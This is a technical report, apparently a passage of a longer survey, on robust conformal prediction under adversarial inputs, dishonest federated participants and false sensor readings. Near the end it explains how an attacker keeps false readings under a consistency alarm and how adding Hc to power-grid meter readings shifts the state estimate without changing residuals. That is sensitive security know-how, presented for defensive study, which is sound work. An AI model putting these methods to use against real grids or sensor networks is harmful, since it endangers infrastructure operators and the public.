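The general construction works the same way. Let q be the ordinary threshold, computed from honest calibration data, and let ε be the farthest the attacker can move an input. A conservative score, s_low(x̃, y), is any lower bound on s(x′, y) over all inputs x′ within ε of x̃. The robust set contains every answer y with s_low(x̃, y) ≤ q.

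The robust set for the altered input always contains the clean set for the original one:

1. Take any answer y in the clean set, so s(x, y) ≤ q.
2. The altered input x̃ is within ε of x, so x is one of the inputs that the conservative score has to allow for. Hence s_low(x̃, y) ≤ s(x, y).
3. It follows that s_low(x̃, y) ≤ q, so y is in the robust set.

The clean set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, so the robust set does too. Exchangeability now needs to hold only for the clean input, which the receiver never sees. Tramèr's theorem on detectors also uses the fact that the clean input lies close to the one received.

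Step 2 assumes that distance is symmetric, but Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that some limits on an attacker are not. If an attacker can delete points from a laser scan but cannot add any, the altered scan has fewer points than the original, so the receiver has to consider every scan that has the received points plus extra ones.

The receiver can also compute worst-case scores during calibration instead of at prediction time. It finds the highest score an attacker could cause on each calibration example and sets the threshold from these scores. Coverage again holds because the worst-case scores of the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, and the attacked score cannot exceed the new case's worst-case score.

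The proof holds for any valid bound, even a useless one. For example, a conservative score of minus infinity gives full coverage because the prediction set then contains every possible answer. A method's merit therefore depends on how tight its bound is and how much computation it takes.

### Averaging over noise

Gendler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, posed the problem in this form and used randomised smoothing to solve it. This method averages the scores of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. If two images are close, the distributions of their noisy copies overlap heavily, so their average scores cannot differ much, whatever network is used.

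Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, give the smoothed score as

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + noise, y)),

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share between 0 and 1 into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Moving the image by ε changes s̃ by at most ε/σ, so s̃ − ε/σ is a conservative score. Here ε is the Euclidean size of the change, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, for example, an average score of 0.80 corresponds to 0.84 on the bell curve. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.34, which corresponds to an average of 0.63, so the clean image's average score could have been that low.

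No one can compute the average exactly. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from random samples without correcting for the sampling error, so their guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples. Yan and colleagues (2024) made the guarantee hold for a finite number of samples by correcting each estimate and adjusting the threshold. Both changes enlarge the prediction sets, so they also proposed transforming the scores to shrink the sets, using extra held-out data to fit the transformation.

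According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, methods of this generation needed about 10,000 passes through the network per image to produce acceptably small prediction sets. One of them, CAS (2024), tightened the bound by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of their average. Its successor, BinCP (2025), bounds a quantile and produces sets of the same size with about 200 passes. Even 200 passes would be hard to complete in a car that has to react within a fraction of a second.

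### Networks that cannot change quickly

Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by restricting the network. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most L × d. Finding the exact L of an ordinary deep network is computationally intractable, and multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid but very loose upper bound. They therefore train networks whose layers are designed to keep L at 1.

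The score for a class y is 1 − sigmoid((f_y − b)/T), where f_y is the network's raw output for that class and b and T are settings. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a change of size ε moves the score by at most ε/(4T). Subtracting that amount, which is 0.075 when T = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, gives the conservative score. The amount is the same for every input, so the receiver can add it to the threshold once instead, and prediction takes no longer than with ordinary conformal prediction.

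They compared the Lipschitz bound with CAS on a single CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.03 and a target coverage of 90%. CAS, with 1,024 noisy passes per image, produced sets of 2.30 classes on average and took 2,615 seconds per run. The Lipschitz bound produced sets of 1.89 classes on average and took 10 seconds. A formal verification tool, which Jeary and colleagues used in 2024 to bound scores without sampling, ran out of memory on this network.

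On ImageNet, at ε = 0.02, the Lipschitz method had 97.4% coverage and took 12 milliseconds per image, but it returned 111 of the 1,000 classes on average, a list few people could use. CAS returned all 1,000 classes and took almost eight seconds per image.

A score that works well on clean data does not always give small robust prediction sets. With a standard network and no attack, the usual softmax score gave slightly smaller sets than the sigmoid score, averaging 1.09 classes against 1.14. With a Lipschitz network at ε = 0.03, the softmax sets averaged 2.38 classes and the sigmoid sets 1.72.

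The restriction on the network also has drawbacks. One of the Lipschitz networks tested classified only 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and even its ordinary conformal sets averaged 2.07 classes. The method covers only input changes measured by Euclidean distance, and it excludes networks built on attention, such as transformers, because there is no fixed limit on how much their outputs can change for a given change in input.

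Massena and colleagues also use the same bound to help anyone who prefers to keep the small ordinary sets. On a separate evaluation set, they count how often the true class would stay in the ordinary set even at the highest score an attacker could cause. After a correction for sampling error, this gives a lower limit on coverage that holds for every attack size at once, with a chosen probability. Gendler and colleagues had published a limit of this kind, but Massena and colleagues found a mistake in its proof, resembling overfitting, that the 2024 paper on CAS had repeated. They use the separate evaluation set to avoid this mistake.

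### One noisy pass

Zargarbashi and colleagues returned to adding noise and asked whether one noisy copy of each image could be enough. Their method adds noise once to each calibration image, computes the scores, and calibrates at a stricter level than the target. It then adds noise once to the new image and outputs the prediction set in the usual way.

Adding independent noise to every example leaves the examples exchangeable, so ordinary coverage still holds for clean inputs. For one particular clean image, let β be the probability, over its random noise, that the set contains the true answer. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, this probability cannot fall below

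Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

The values of β differ from image to image, and conformal prediction guarantees only that their average is at least 1 − α. The formula is convex in β, so the average of the lower bounds is at least the lower bound at the average β. Applying the formula to 1 − α therefore gives a valid lower bound on the average. To reach a target of 90% with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the designer has to calibrate at 96.3%.

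The larger of their two systems removes the noise with a diffusion model and then classifies the image with a transformer. On an H100 processor, it handled 1,000 ImageNet images in 33 seconds with one pass per image; 128 passes per image would take an hour and eleven minutes. With one pass, the prediction sets were about as large as those of BinCP with roughly 70 to 110 passes. BinCP does better with more passes than that, especially against large changes.

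This guarantee is weaker than the one in the three-step proof because it holds only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows which noise the receiver will add can break the guarantee, so the receiver has to draw the noise after the message arrives and keep the random seed secret. The same image can also yield a small prediction set on one draw and a large one on the next, though this happened less with BinCP.

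They also applied the method to street scenes, where the system marks pixels that might belong to a pedestrian and may miss, on average, up to 15% of the pixels that do. Pedestrians took up 1.6% of the average image. The ordinary method marked 18.9% of it, and the robust version, which allowed for changes of size 0.06, marked 25.2%. A car that treated every marked region as occupied would often stop when the road was empty.

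### How large a change the guarantees cover

The table shows results from Massena and colleagues and from Zargarbashi and colleagues, all for a target coverage of 90%. The fourth column, calculated for this report, gives the permitted change in brightness steps (of which there are 255) if it is spread evenly over the image. For ImageNet, the calculation assumes images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Method and dataset | Passes per image | Permitted change (Euclidean) | Steps per colour value | Coverage | Average set size |
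|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 92.8% | 1.89 of 10 |
| CAS, same network | 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 94.6% | 2.30 of 10 |
| One noisy pass, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 96.6% | 3.74 of 10 |
| One noisy pass, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 99.0% | 5.30 of 10 |
| One noisy pass, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Lipschitz network, ImageNet | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 97.4% | 111 of 1,000 |
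| One noisy pass, ImageNet | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 92.1% | 14 of 1,000 |
| One noisy pass, ImageNet | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 96.4% | 34 of 1,000 |
| One noisy pass, ImageNet | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 98.9% | 98 of 1,000 |

The rows do not rank the methods cleanly because the methods were tested on different networks. Zargarbashi and colleagues used networks trained on noisy images, whereas Massena and colleagues tested CAS for ImageNet on a network with only standard training. That is probably much of the reason CAS returned every class there. Zargarbashi and colleagues also report smaller sets than the Lipschitz method at that method's own small radii, but they used a large pretrained transformer, which the Lipschitz method cannot use. This result still favours the noisy pass for someone who can choose the network.

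The jump from 5.30 classes to all ten on CIFAR-10 appears to come from the size of the calibration set. A change of 0.75 requires calibration at 99.7%. The calibration set was a tenth of 2,048 images, about 205, so the threshold would be the 206th smallest of 205 scores. That score does not exist, so the prediction set has to contain every class. With a larger calibration set, the jump would occur at a larger change, although Zargarbashi and colleagues write that the set's size does not affect the final performance.

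All of these changes are small compared with those used in attack experiments. Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually change each colour value by at most 8/255. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by that much moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than twice the distance at which the single-pass method returned every class. Qian and Xing tested the method of Gendler and colleagues against attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-100, and it did not keep its coverage. The method's guarantee is stated in terms of Euclidean distance, so this result does not contradict the proof, but a designer who confused that distance with the limit per colour value would be relying on a guarantee that does not apply.

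### Attacks that enlarge the set

An attacker can leave the true answer in the set and add wrong answers until the set is useless. This is the conformal version of an underconfidence attack, and the coverage guarantee does not prevent it. In the distance example, the attacker could leave the output at 20.0 m and raise the spread from 0.5 to 0.7 m. The robust interval would then be 20.0 ± (1.5 + 1.8 × 0.9), or 6.24 m wide. The interval would contain the true distance, and a cautiously programmed car would brake.

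Bao and colleagues designed an attack for this purpose. Conformal prediction includes every class whose output reaches the threshold, but the attacker may not know the threshold. They replace it with the network's output for the true class and maximise

Σₖ sigmoid((fₖ − f_y)/T),

where the sum runs over all classes k, and y is the true one. This is a smooth count of the classes that score about as high as the true class or higher. When the count is large, any threshold low enough to admit the true class admits many wrong ones too. The attacker does not need to know the target coverage, but does need the correct label.

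The matching defence trains the network on images altered by this attack. It splits each batch of training images in two, computes a threshold from one part, attacks the other, and adjusts the network so that the prediction set keeps the true class and excludes the wrong ones.

The new attack and defence were tested on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. For a network trained with TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, prediction sets averaged 1.51 classes on clean images and 4.02 under the new attack. For a network trained with the new defence, the averages were 1.24 and 3.11. Ordinary PGD enlarged the sets almost as much for the TRADES network, to 3.96 classes, and slightly more for the new defence, to 3.24, so an attacker gains little from the specialised method.

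On CIFAR-100 the advantage of the defence almost disappears. Under the new attack, prediction sets averaged 32.1 classes with the defence and 32.3 with TRADES, and under PGD the TRADES sets were smaller. Bao and colleagues suggest that larger training batches would help, but their hardware could not support them.

Coverage stayed close to 90% throughout by design, because the calibration images were attacked as well as the test images, which restores exchangeability. The results therefore show how large the prediction sets become when the defender knows the attack and calibrates for it, but not whether coverage would hold if only the test images were attacked.

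### Calibrating on attacked data

A defender rarely knows the attack in advance, and Qian and Xing study what happens when the defender guesses its strength wrong. They attack the calibration images with one strength and the test images with another. According to their analysis, a stronger calibration attack raises coverage, and for any calibration strength, coverage stays within a chosen tolerance over a range of test strengths. A stronger calibration attack shifts that range upward without changing its length.

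A transformer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and calibrated at 8/255 had coverage of 93.0% against test attacks of 2/255, 89.3% at 8/255 and 85.2% at 14/255. A defender who guessed the attack strength roughly right would therefore miss the target by only a few points. But the prediction sets contained about eight of the ten classes. Adversarial training at 4/255 reduced them to about 4.4 classes, and training at 8/255 reduced them to between 2.7 and 3.0, with coverage between 89.9% and 91.7%.

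The pattern reversed when adversarial training was strengthened to 12/255 and calibration stayed at 8/255. The sets shrank to between 1.1 and 1.2 classes, but coverage was only 70.7% against the weakest test attack and rose to 92.0% against the strongest, so a defender who prepared for a strong attack would have been least safe against a mild one. Qian and Xing do not mention these rows when they conclude that the results agree with their theory.

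The attack they used may be the reason. It changes every pixel by the full budget in a single step, and they used it for training, calibration and testing. When they trained at 12/255 and calibrated and tested at 16/255, the prediction sets contained the true class 90% of the time and averaged 1.03 classes. That implies far higher accuracy than the 64% that one of the robust networks tested by Ledda and colleagues kept under an attack half as strong. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned to recognise traces of the single-step attack, which are fainter when the attack is weaker. Testing with PGD would help to settle this.

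A conservative score bounds the damage from every possible change within the limit, whereas an attacked calibration set reflects only the damage from one attack method, and a better attack may do more. Calibrating under attack takes far less computing than smoothing and can handle changes of 8/255, where the provable methods are of little use. But its coverage depends on the real attack being no stronger than the one the defender used for calibration.

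### When the sender can replace the whole message

Every robust prediction set in this section depends on a limit on how far the attacker can alter the input, but a hostile agent that writes its own messages does not have to stay within such a limit.

In the distance example, suppose the car computes its estimate partly from another car's message, and a forged message moves the output to 30.0 m with a spread of 0.3 m. The robust interval runs from 27.6 to 32.4 m, and the true distance is 7.4 m below its lower end. The interval does not show that the attacker has exceeded the assumed limit. Raising the limit to include every possible message would not help, because the interval would then contain almost every distance.

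The objection holds for a limit that the designer only assumes, but the receiver can also enforce one. Suppose the car first estimates the distance from its own sensors and never lets a message move that estimate by more than 0.75 m or the spread by more than 0.1 m. An honest message and any forged one then produce estimates that differ by at most 1.5 m and spreads that differ by at most 0.2 m. If the car applied the same rule to the calibration data, it can use the robust interval from the example, and the coverage proof holds even if the sender replaces the entire message.

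Capping a message's influence on the receiver's estimate works best when the receiver least needs the message, such as when a car can already see the vehicle ahead. At the junction, the first car has almost no estimate of its own, and the second car's data is valuable because it can change "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian". A cap tight enough to stop a forged message from reversing the answer would also stop an honest one. To block forged messages but still use honest ones, the receiver needs a different assumption, such as a limit on how many senders are dishonest, and several senders that can see the same stretch of road.

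## Shared calibration data with dishonest participants

A limit on how many participants are dishonest can also protect the calibration data, which the robust prediction sets above took to be honest. Car fleets, hospitals or banks may each hold too few labelled examples to calibrate well alone, while privacy rules stop them from pooling the examples. They can instead send their scores, or a summary of them, to a server that sets one threshold for everybody. A party that sends false scores then changes everybody's prediction sets without touching a test input. (Qian and Xing also calibrated on altered examples, but there the defender made the alterations.)

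### One threshold from many parties

Researchers call this arrangement federated conformal prediction. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes K parties that use a shared model to score their own examples, N in total. The server sets the threshold at the score ranked (N + K)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target coverage. Ten fleets with 100 examples each and a 90% target would use the 909th smallest score, while a single owner of all 1,000 examples would use the 901st. If everyone is honest, coverage lies between 90% and about 91%.

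Each party's new cases must be exchangeable with its own calibration examples, but the parties may differ from one another. The coverage guarantee therefore applies to the average over the parties, weighted by how much data each holds, so one party's coverage can be far below a 90% target while the others' is above it.

Parties usually send a compressed summary of their scores, which saves bandwidth and reveals less but adds a small error. Some methods don't use a server. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), neighbouring agents can compute the threshold by exchanging messages.

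### How far false scores move the threshold

Suppose 1,000 scores form a single pool and the threshold is the 901st smallest. If 50 of them are false and lie below every honest score, the threshold is the 851st smallest of the 950 honest scores. By the same rank argument as before, a new honest score falls at or below it with probability 851/951, or 89.5%.

Now suppose 100 scores are false and lie above every honest score. Only 900 honest scores remain, so the 901st smallest score is false and the attacker chooses the threshold. If the threshold is high enough, the prediction set contains every possible answer.

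| False scores out of 1,000 | Coverage if they are very low | Coverage if they are very high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 50 | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| 99 | 88.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 88.9% | 100%, with unlimited sets |
| 300 | 85.7% | 100%, with unlimited sets |
| 500 | 80.0% | 100%, with unlimited sets |

If a share p of the scores is false and low, the miss rate on honest data rises from α, the error rate the designer chose to permit, to about α/(1 − p). Dishonest participants must therefore supply half of all scores to double it. They can make the prediction sets uselessly large with a share of only α, by submitting false high scores. A stricter target makes this second attack easier, and at a 99% target one false score in a hundred is enough.

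Experiments agree closely with this arithmetic. Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, had 20 of 100 parties report scores of zero. Coverage without a defence fell to 87.5%, exactly what the formula gives. With 40% of the parties dishonest, the formula gives 83.3%, and Kang and colleagues measured between 80.5% and 83.7% on five datasets. When the dishonest parties pushed the threshold the other way, the sets contained every class, including all 200 on a dataset called Tiny-ImageNet. (Anyone comparing the two papers should know that they use the names "coverage attack" and "efficiency attack" for opposite things.)

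Unlimited sets reduce a system's usefulness more, but users would notice them at once. A fall from 90% to 87.5% is hard to notice without fresh labelled data from a trusted source.

### Removing the parties that look unusual

Kang and colleagues try to identify the dishonest parties and leave them out. If K_b parties are honest, their method works as follows:

1. Each party divides the range of possible scores into H bins and reports the share of its scores in each bin.
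2. The server measures the distance between every pair of these histograms.
3. It gives each party a suspicion score, the average distance to the K_b − 1 parties nearest to it.
4. It keeps the K_b parties with the lowest suspicion scores and sets the threshold from their histograms.

This defence requires more honest parties than dishonest ones. If there are K_b honest parties, a liar has at most K_b − 2 fellow liars, so at least one of its K_b − 1 nearest neighbours is honest, and sending a histogram far from the honest ones raises the liar's suspicion score. If there were as many liars as honest parties, the liars could all send the same false histogram and have suspicion scores of zero. A liar who stays close to the honest histograms will probably remain in the pool, but it can then move the threshold only a little. It also can't overstate its sample size, because the server already has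 that number from the training stage.

The server must also decide how many parties to remove, because removing too few leaves dishonest parties in the pool and removing too many discards honest data. Kang and colleagues rank the parties by suspicion score and try every possible number of removals, each time fitting a normal distribution to the less suspicious histograms. They choose the number for which those histograms fit the distribution best compared with the rest. Their proof that this finds the right number assumes that all the honest histograms come from one normal distribution.

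With 40% of the parties dishonest, the method restored coverage to between 89.7% and 90.3% when false scores would have lowered it. When false scores would have enlarged the prediction sets, it cut their average size on Tiny-ImageNet from 200 classes to 44. Random noise added to the scores was harder to handle, and coverage ended between 90.0% and 92.8%.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. With probability 1 − β, coverage is at least 1 − α, minus a small error from the histograms and two penalties. The first penalty is

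(Hz / 2√n) × (1 + 2N_m / (n(1 − τ))),

where n is the number of examples held by the smallest honest party, N_m is the number held by all the dishonest ones together, and τ is the ratio of dishonest to honest parties. The factor z is a point on the bell curve that depends on β, H and K_b. Take ten bins, nine honest parties and one dishonest one, with 10,000 examples each and β = 5%. The penalty is then 56 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees coverage of only 34%. The same liar could lower coverage only to 88.9% if the server had no defence at all. Each party would need a million examples to bring the penalty below six points. Kang and colleagues call their bounds tight on the strength of a test on Tiny-ImageNet, and they derive another version from a different inequality. At ordinary sample sizes, though, the experiments are the better evidence for the method.

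Lari and colleagues add protection during training by having each party exchange only a random subset of the model's parameters per round. In their main test, the subset was 30%, which cut the expected energy of a liar's noise to 30%. The prediction intervals were about 14% narrower than with filtering alone. However, the simulated liars added noise regardless of which parameters the server had selected, and the proof does not cover an attacker who adapts to the selection.

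How well the filter works also depends on its settings. In one of their experiments with noisy scores, the server caught more than 97% of the liars when it used 100 bins, but missed about five of the 20 when it used 25. Even then, coverage rose only to 90.7%, because the liars it missed did little damage. When the server did not know how many liars there were, a rule based on distance from the median histogram caught all 20, but it also removed about one honest party on average.

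### When an honest party looks like a liar

Wrongly removing one party of 80 does little harm if they all have similar data. But *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) calls differences between parties "the rule rather than the exception". The second penalty in Kang and colleagues' bound allows for them. It is

N_m σ / (n(1 − τ)),

where σ is the largest distance between the true histograms of any two honest parties. A σ of 0.1 means that about 5% of one party's scores would have to change bins to match the other's.

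Kang and colleagues write that coverage approaches its target when the honest parties have enough data, but this holds only if the dishonest parties' data do not also grow. When every party collects ten times as much data, N_m/n and this penalty stay the same. With one dishonest party among ten equal parties and a σ of 0.1, the penalty is 11 points however much data they have. With four dishonest parties among ten, it is 120 points, which leaves no guarantee.

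The filter can lower coverage by removing an honest but unusual party. Suppose that nine honest fleets drive in clear weather and have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. A tenth fleet, also honest, drives in fog and has scores spread evenly from 0 to 2. With all ten in the pool, the threshold is 0.947. Coverage is 94.7% for the clear-weather fleets and 47% for the fog fleet, for an average of 90%. If the server removes the fog fleet as an outlier, the threshold falls to 0.9, coverage falls to 90% and 45%, and the average falls to 85.5%. This 4.5-point drop is about four times what a single liar could cause by sending low scores in a pool of ten similar fleets.

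A dishonest clear-weather fleet could cause this by reporting a typical histogram. A server set to remove one dishonest fleet will then remove the fog fleet instead.

Kang and colleagues tested honest parties with different data by giving them unequal mixes of classes. Even in the most uneven setting, with 40% of parties dishonest, coverage stayed between 89.5% and 91.3% on four datasets. They argue that scores differ less between parties than training updates do, because all parties score their data with the same well-trained model. This is plausible when parties differ only in which classes they see, but fog makes the model itself less accurate, which changes the scores directly. Kang and colleagues also measured average coverage on a common test set, which can hide low coverage for one party. Lari and colleagues' filtering proof excludes the problem of differences between honest parties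 by assuming that they would all have the same distribution of errors under an ideal model.

A separate threshold would serve the fog fleet better than a pooled one. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) calibrates for groups defined in advance, using summaries that the server can merge. But dividing the data makes each threshold easier to attack. If 200 of the 1,000 scores come from fog, 20 false ones among them are enough to control the fog threshold at a 90% target, although they make up only 2% of the pool.

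### Limiting what each example can change

In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) split the calibration data into separate parts, compute a prediction set from each, and combine the sets by voting on each class. A fixed property of each example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines which part it goes into. Inserting, deleting or relabelling one example therefore affects only one vote. The method does not try to identify dishonest participants.

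The main calibration test used 22 parts and a 90% target, for which the formula requires 18 votes. A class with all 22 votes stays in the set if an attacker poisons four examples, but five well-placed ones could remove it. A class with only two votes stays out unless the attacker poisons at least 16. Adding a wrong answer is therefore harder than removing a right one, the reverse of what happens with a single pooled threshold.

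They calibrated on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With four poisoned images, more than 93% of the prediction sets provably could not lose a class, and with 15, more than 87% provably could not gain one. These certificates apply to each prediction set separately, which is stricter than a guarantee about average coverage. The vote did not make the sets larger. Their average size was 0.94 classes, which is below one because some sets were empty. Coverage on clean data was 90.2%. That measurement is useful because the formula for the number of votes treats the votes as independent, although all 22 concern the same image.

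Poisoned training data need a different defence. The coverage guarantee holds even for a bad model, so poisoning the training data does not break it by itself. An attacker who knows the calibration examples is more dangerous, because they can make the model perform better on those examples than on new cases. Scholten and Günnemann train 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and use their votes as the score. This enlarged the prediction sets to 3.18 classes on average. With four poisoned training images, only 34% of the sets were guaranteed not to lose a class. With three poisoned images in the training data and three in the calibration data, 31% were.

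All these certificates are stated in numbers of examples, so a dishonest fleet that contributes 100 examples could have some in every part. A designer could instead give each party its own part, so that one liar controls only one vote. With 22 parties, four or fewer liars could not then remove a class that all 22 sets contained. Each party would need at least nine examples for a 90% coverage target. But the coverage proof assumes that all the parts come from the same source, so the fog fleet would again be a problem.

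### Giving every party the same questions

A party that helps score both calibration examples and new cases can lie at both stages. It reports low scores during calibration, which lowers the threshold, and then high scores for the true answer on new cases. Filtering the calibration data does not stop the second lie. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) simulated this attack with two dishonest parties out of 16. Five of seven common ways of combining the scores missed the 90% target, one by more than 30 points.

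In their system, each party searches its own document collection and scores the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. A central hub sends all parties the same calibration questions but withholds the correct answers. The hub has no information about which parties are honest, but the method assumes that at most A of the K parties are dishonest. The honest parties therefore form one of the groups with at least K − A members, of which there are 137 when K = 16 and A = 2.

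For each group, the hub averages the members' scores on every calibration question and computes a threshold from the averages. It includes an answer if at least one group's average score for that answer is at or below that group's threshold. The hub always checks the truly honest group, so the final set contains every answer that this group would have included on its own. Coverage is therefore at least 90%, whatever the others report.

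Using the same group at both stages keeps the sets small. In the paper's example, 14 parties give calibration scores of 0 and score the wrong answer "wood" at 0.1, while two others give 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. The highest threshold from any group is 0.114 and the lowest average for "wood" is 0.1, so a rule that compared those two numbers would include "wood". But the numbers come from different groups, and no single group supports "wood", because every party scored it 0.1 higher than its own calibration scores.

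This method places no limit on how much honest parties can differ, since it never compares them with one another. Dubey and colleagues also tried a shortcut with 16 language models as the parties, removing the two that had made the most mistakes on separate questions. The sets became smaller, but in two thirds of the runs they lost answers that the honest models supported. The full method has the drawback that calibration data are no longer private. The hub needs questions with trusted answers that it may send to every party, so hospitals whose calibration data are patient records cannot use the method.

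The coverage guarantee holds for any A below K, even without an honest majority, but the sets grow as A rises. The theory limits how implausible the extra answers can be only while A is less than about a third of the parties. In simulations where the liars sent the highest possible score at both stages, raising A from two to six added only about a fifth of an answer per question.

Parties may also fail at random. The guarantee then falls by at most the probability that more than A of them fail. If 16 parties each fail independently 5% of the time, that probability is 4.3% for A = 2, and guaranteed coverage is about 86%. For A = 4, the probability is below 0.1%. This calculation does not apply to an attacker who can register extra participants under false names. Dubey and colleagues exclude that case by assuming the hub has verified every party's identity.

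## Sensor networks with false readings and false variances

Calibration needs examples with known answers. A sensor network usually has none during fusion, when a computer called the fusion centre combines the readings, so the centre relies on the accuracy that each sensor reports for itself. A Byzantine sensor can do a great deal of damage even though, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes, it usually has no access to what the other sensors observed or reported.

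### Weighting reports by their claimed precision

Suppose several sensors measure the same distance, and sensor i reports zᵢ with a variance of σᵢ². If their errors are independent and average zero, any weighted average of the reports is right on average. With weights wᵢ that add up to one, its variance is Σ wᵢ²σᵢ². Moving a little weight from sensor i to sensor j changes this variance at a rate of 2wⱼσⱼ² − 2wᵢσᵢ². At the minimum no such move can help, so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for every sensor, which makes each weight proportional to 1/σᵢ². The fused estimate and its variance are then

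x̂ = Σ(zᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²) and 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

For example, two sensors with variances of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the fused variance is 0.8, lower than the better sensor's. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) use a more general version of this rule and note that three common statistical criteria lead to it when the errors are normally distributed.

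The formula for the fused variance uses only the variances that the sensors claim, not their readings. Unlike an ensemble's variance, the fused variance therefore stays the same whether the sensors agree or contradict each other.

### What a false variance does

In an invented example, the true distance is 10 m, and three honest agents report 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 m, each with a variance of 1. A lying agent reports 15 m with a variance of 0.01. Inverse-variance weighting gives the liar a weight of 100 and the honest agents a combined weight of 3. The fused estimate is therefore 1,530/103, or 14.85 m, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m, so its error is nearly 50 standard deviations.

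If the fusion centre treats every claimed variance below 1 as 1, the estimate becomes 11.25 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The estimate is still wrong, but only by 2.5 standard deviations. However, the floor also discounts accurate sensors. If the fourth agent were honest and had a very accurate laser, the floor would raise the fused standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 m for no benefit.

The fusion centre can also check whether the reports are consistent. It subtracts the fused estimate from each reading to get a residual, squares the residual, divides by the claimed variance and adds up the results. With four honest sensors, the total averages 3 and exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time. The false reading of 15 m raises the total to 73, which is above any reasonable alarm threshold.

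But a more careful liar could report 11.6 m, still with a variance of 0.01. The total is then 7.5, so the alarm stays off, and the fused estimate is 11.55 m, wrong by 16 of its own standard deviations. With the variance floor, the liar could report up to 13.2 m without triggering the alarm but would move the estimate by only 0.8 m, or 1.6 standard deviations. The liar cannot see the other readings, so it has to guess the largest false reading that will avoid the alarm, but it can make a good guess from its own honest measurement of the distance.

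After an alarm, the fusion centre has to identify the false reading. According to Liu and colleagues, early methods for power grids removed the reading with the largest normalised residual (the residual divided by its expected standard deviation) and repeated the test. This works in the example with one liar at 15 m, because the liar's normalised residual is 8.5 and the largest honest one is 5.1. If a second liar also reports 15 m with a variance of 0.01, the two false readings support each other and their normalised residuals fall to about 1, while that of the agent reporting 9.8 m is still 5.1. The rule then removes the three honest agents one after another and keeps the two liars. Engineers knew that bad readings could reinforce each other and developed better ways to identify such groups, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods still relied on the size of the residuals to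 detect that there was a problem.

A malicious agent's readings can be correct on average. *Distributed Filtering Design with Enhanced Resilience to Coordinated Byzantine Attacks* (2023) considers agents that coordinate the random noise they add to the estimates they share. The noise has zero mean, which makes the agents harder to detect. It adds no bias but makes the reports less precise than they appear, so a receiver that trusts their implied precision will understate its own uncertainty.

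### False readings that fit the power grid

An attacker can avoid detection by keeping false readings within the tolerance of the consistency check, but this limits the size of the error. In a system that estimates many quantities at once, an attacker may be able to introduce an error of any size without changing the residuals.

The control centre of a power grid estimates the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each connection point (or bus), from meters that measure power flows. In the linear approximation that Liu and colleagues study, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state, e is the meter error, and the matrix H depends on the layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines. The estimate is

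x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W is a diagonal matrix of the reciprocals of the meters' variances. If every meter measured the same single quantity, H would be a column of ones and this would be the inverse-variance average. The control centre raises an alarm if the vector of residuals, z − Hx̂, is longer than a set threshold.

At a junction in a power grid, one line might bring in 20 megawatts while two others carry away 12 and 8. An attacker who changes the incoming reading to 25 creates a contradiction, since more power would enter than leave. If the attacker also changes the 8 to 13, the readings are consistent again. They now correspond to a state the grid could really be in, which is the intuition Dán and Sandberg give in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*.

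In general, the attacker picks any change c to the state and adds Hc to the readings. Two lines of algebra show the result:

x̂_attacked = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate moves by c and the residual does not change, so the alarm is no more likely to go off. The estimate's covariance, (HᵀWH)⁻¹, does not change either, because it depends only on the grid and the claimed variances. The control centre therefore has a wrong estimate with the same stated uncertainty as it would have without the attack.

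The attacker must know H and control the right meters. Liu and colleagues stress that neither is easy. H changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in protected substations, but an attacker could instead alter the readings on their way to the control centre.

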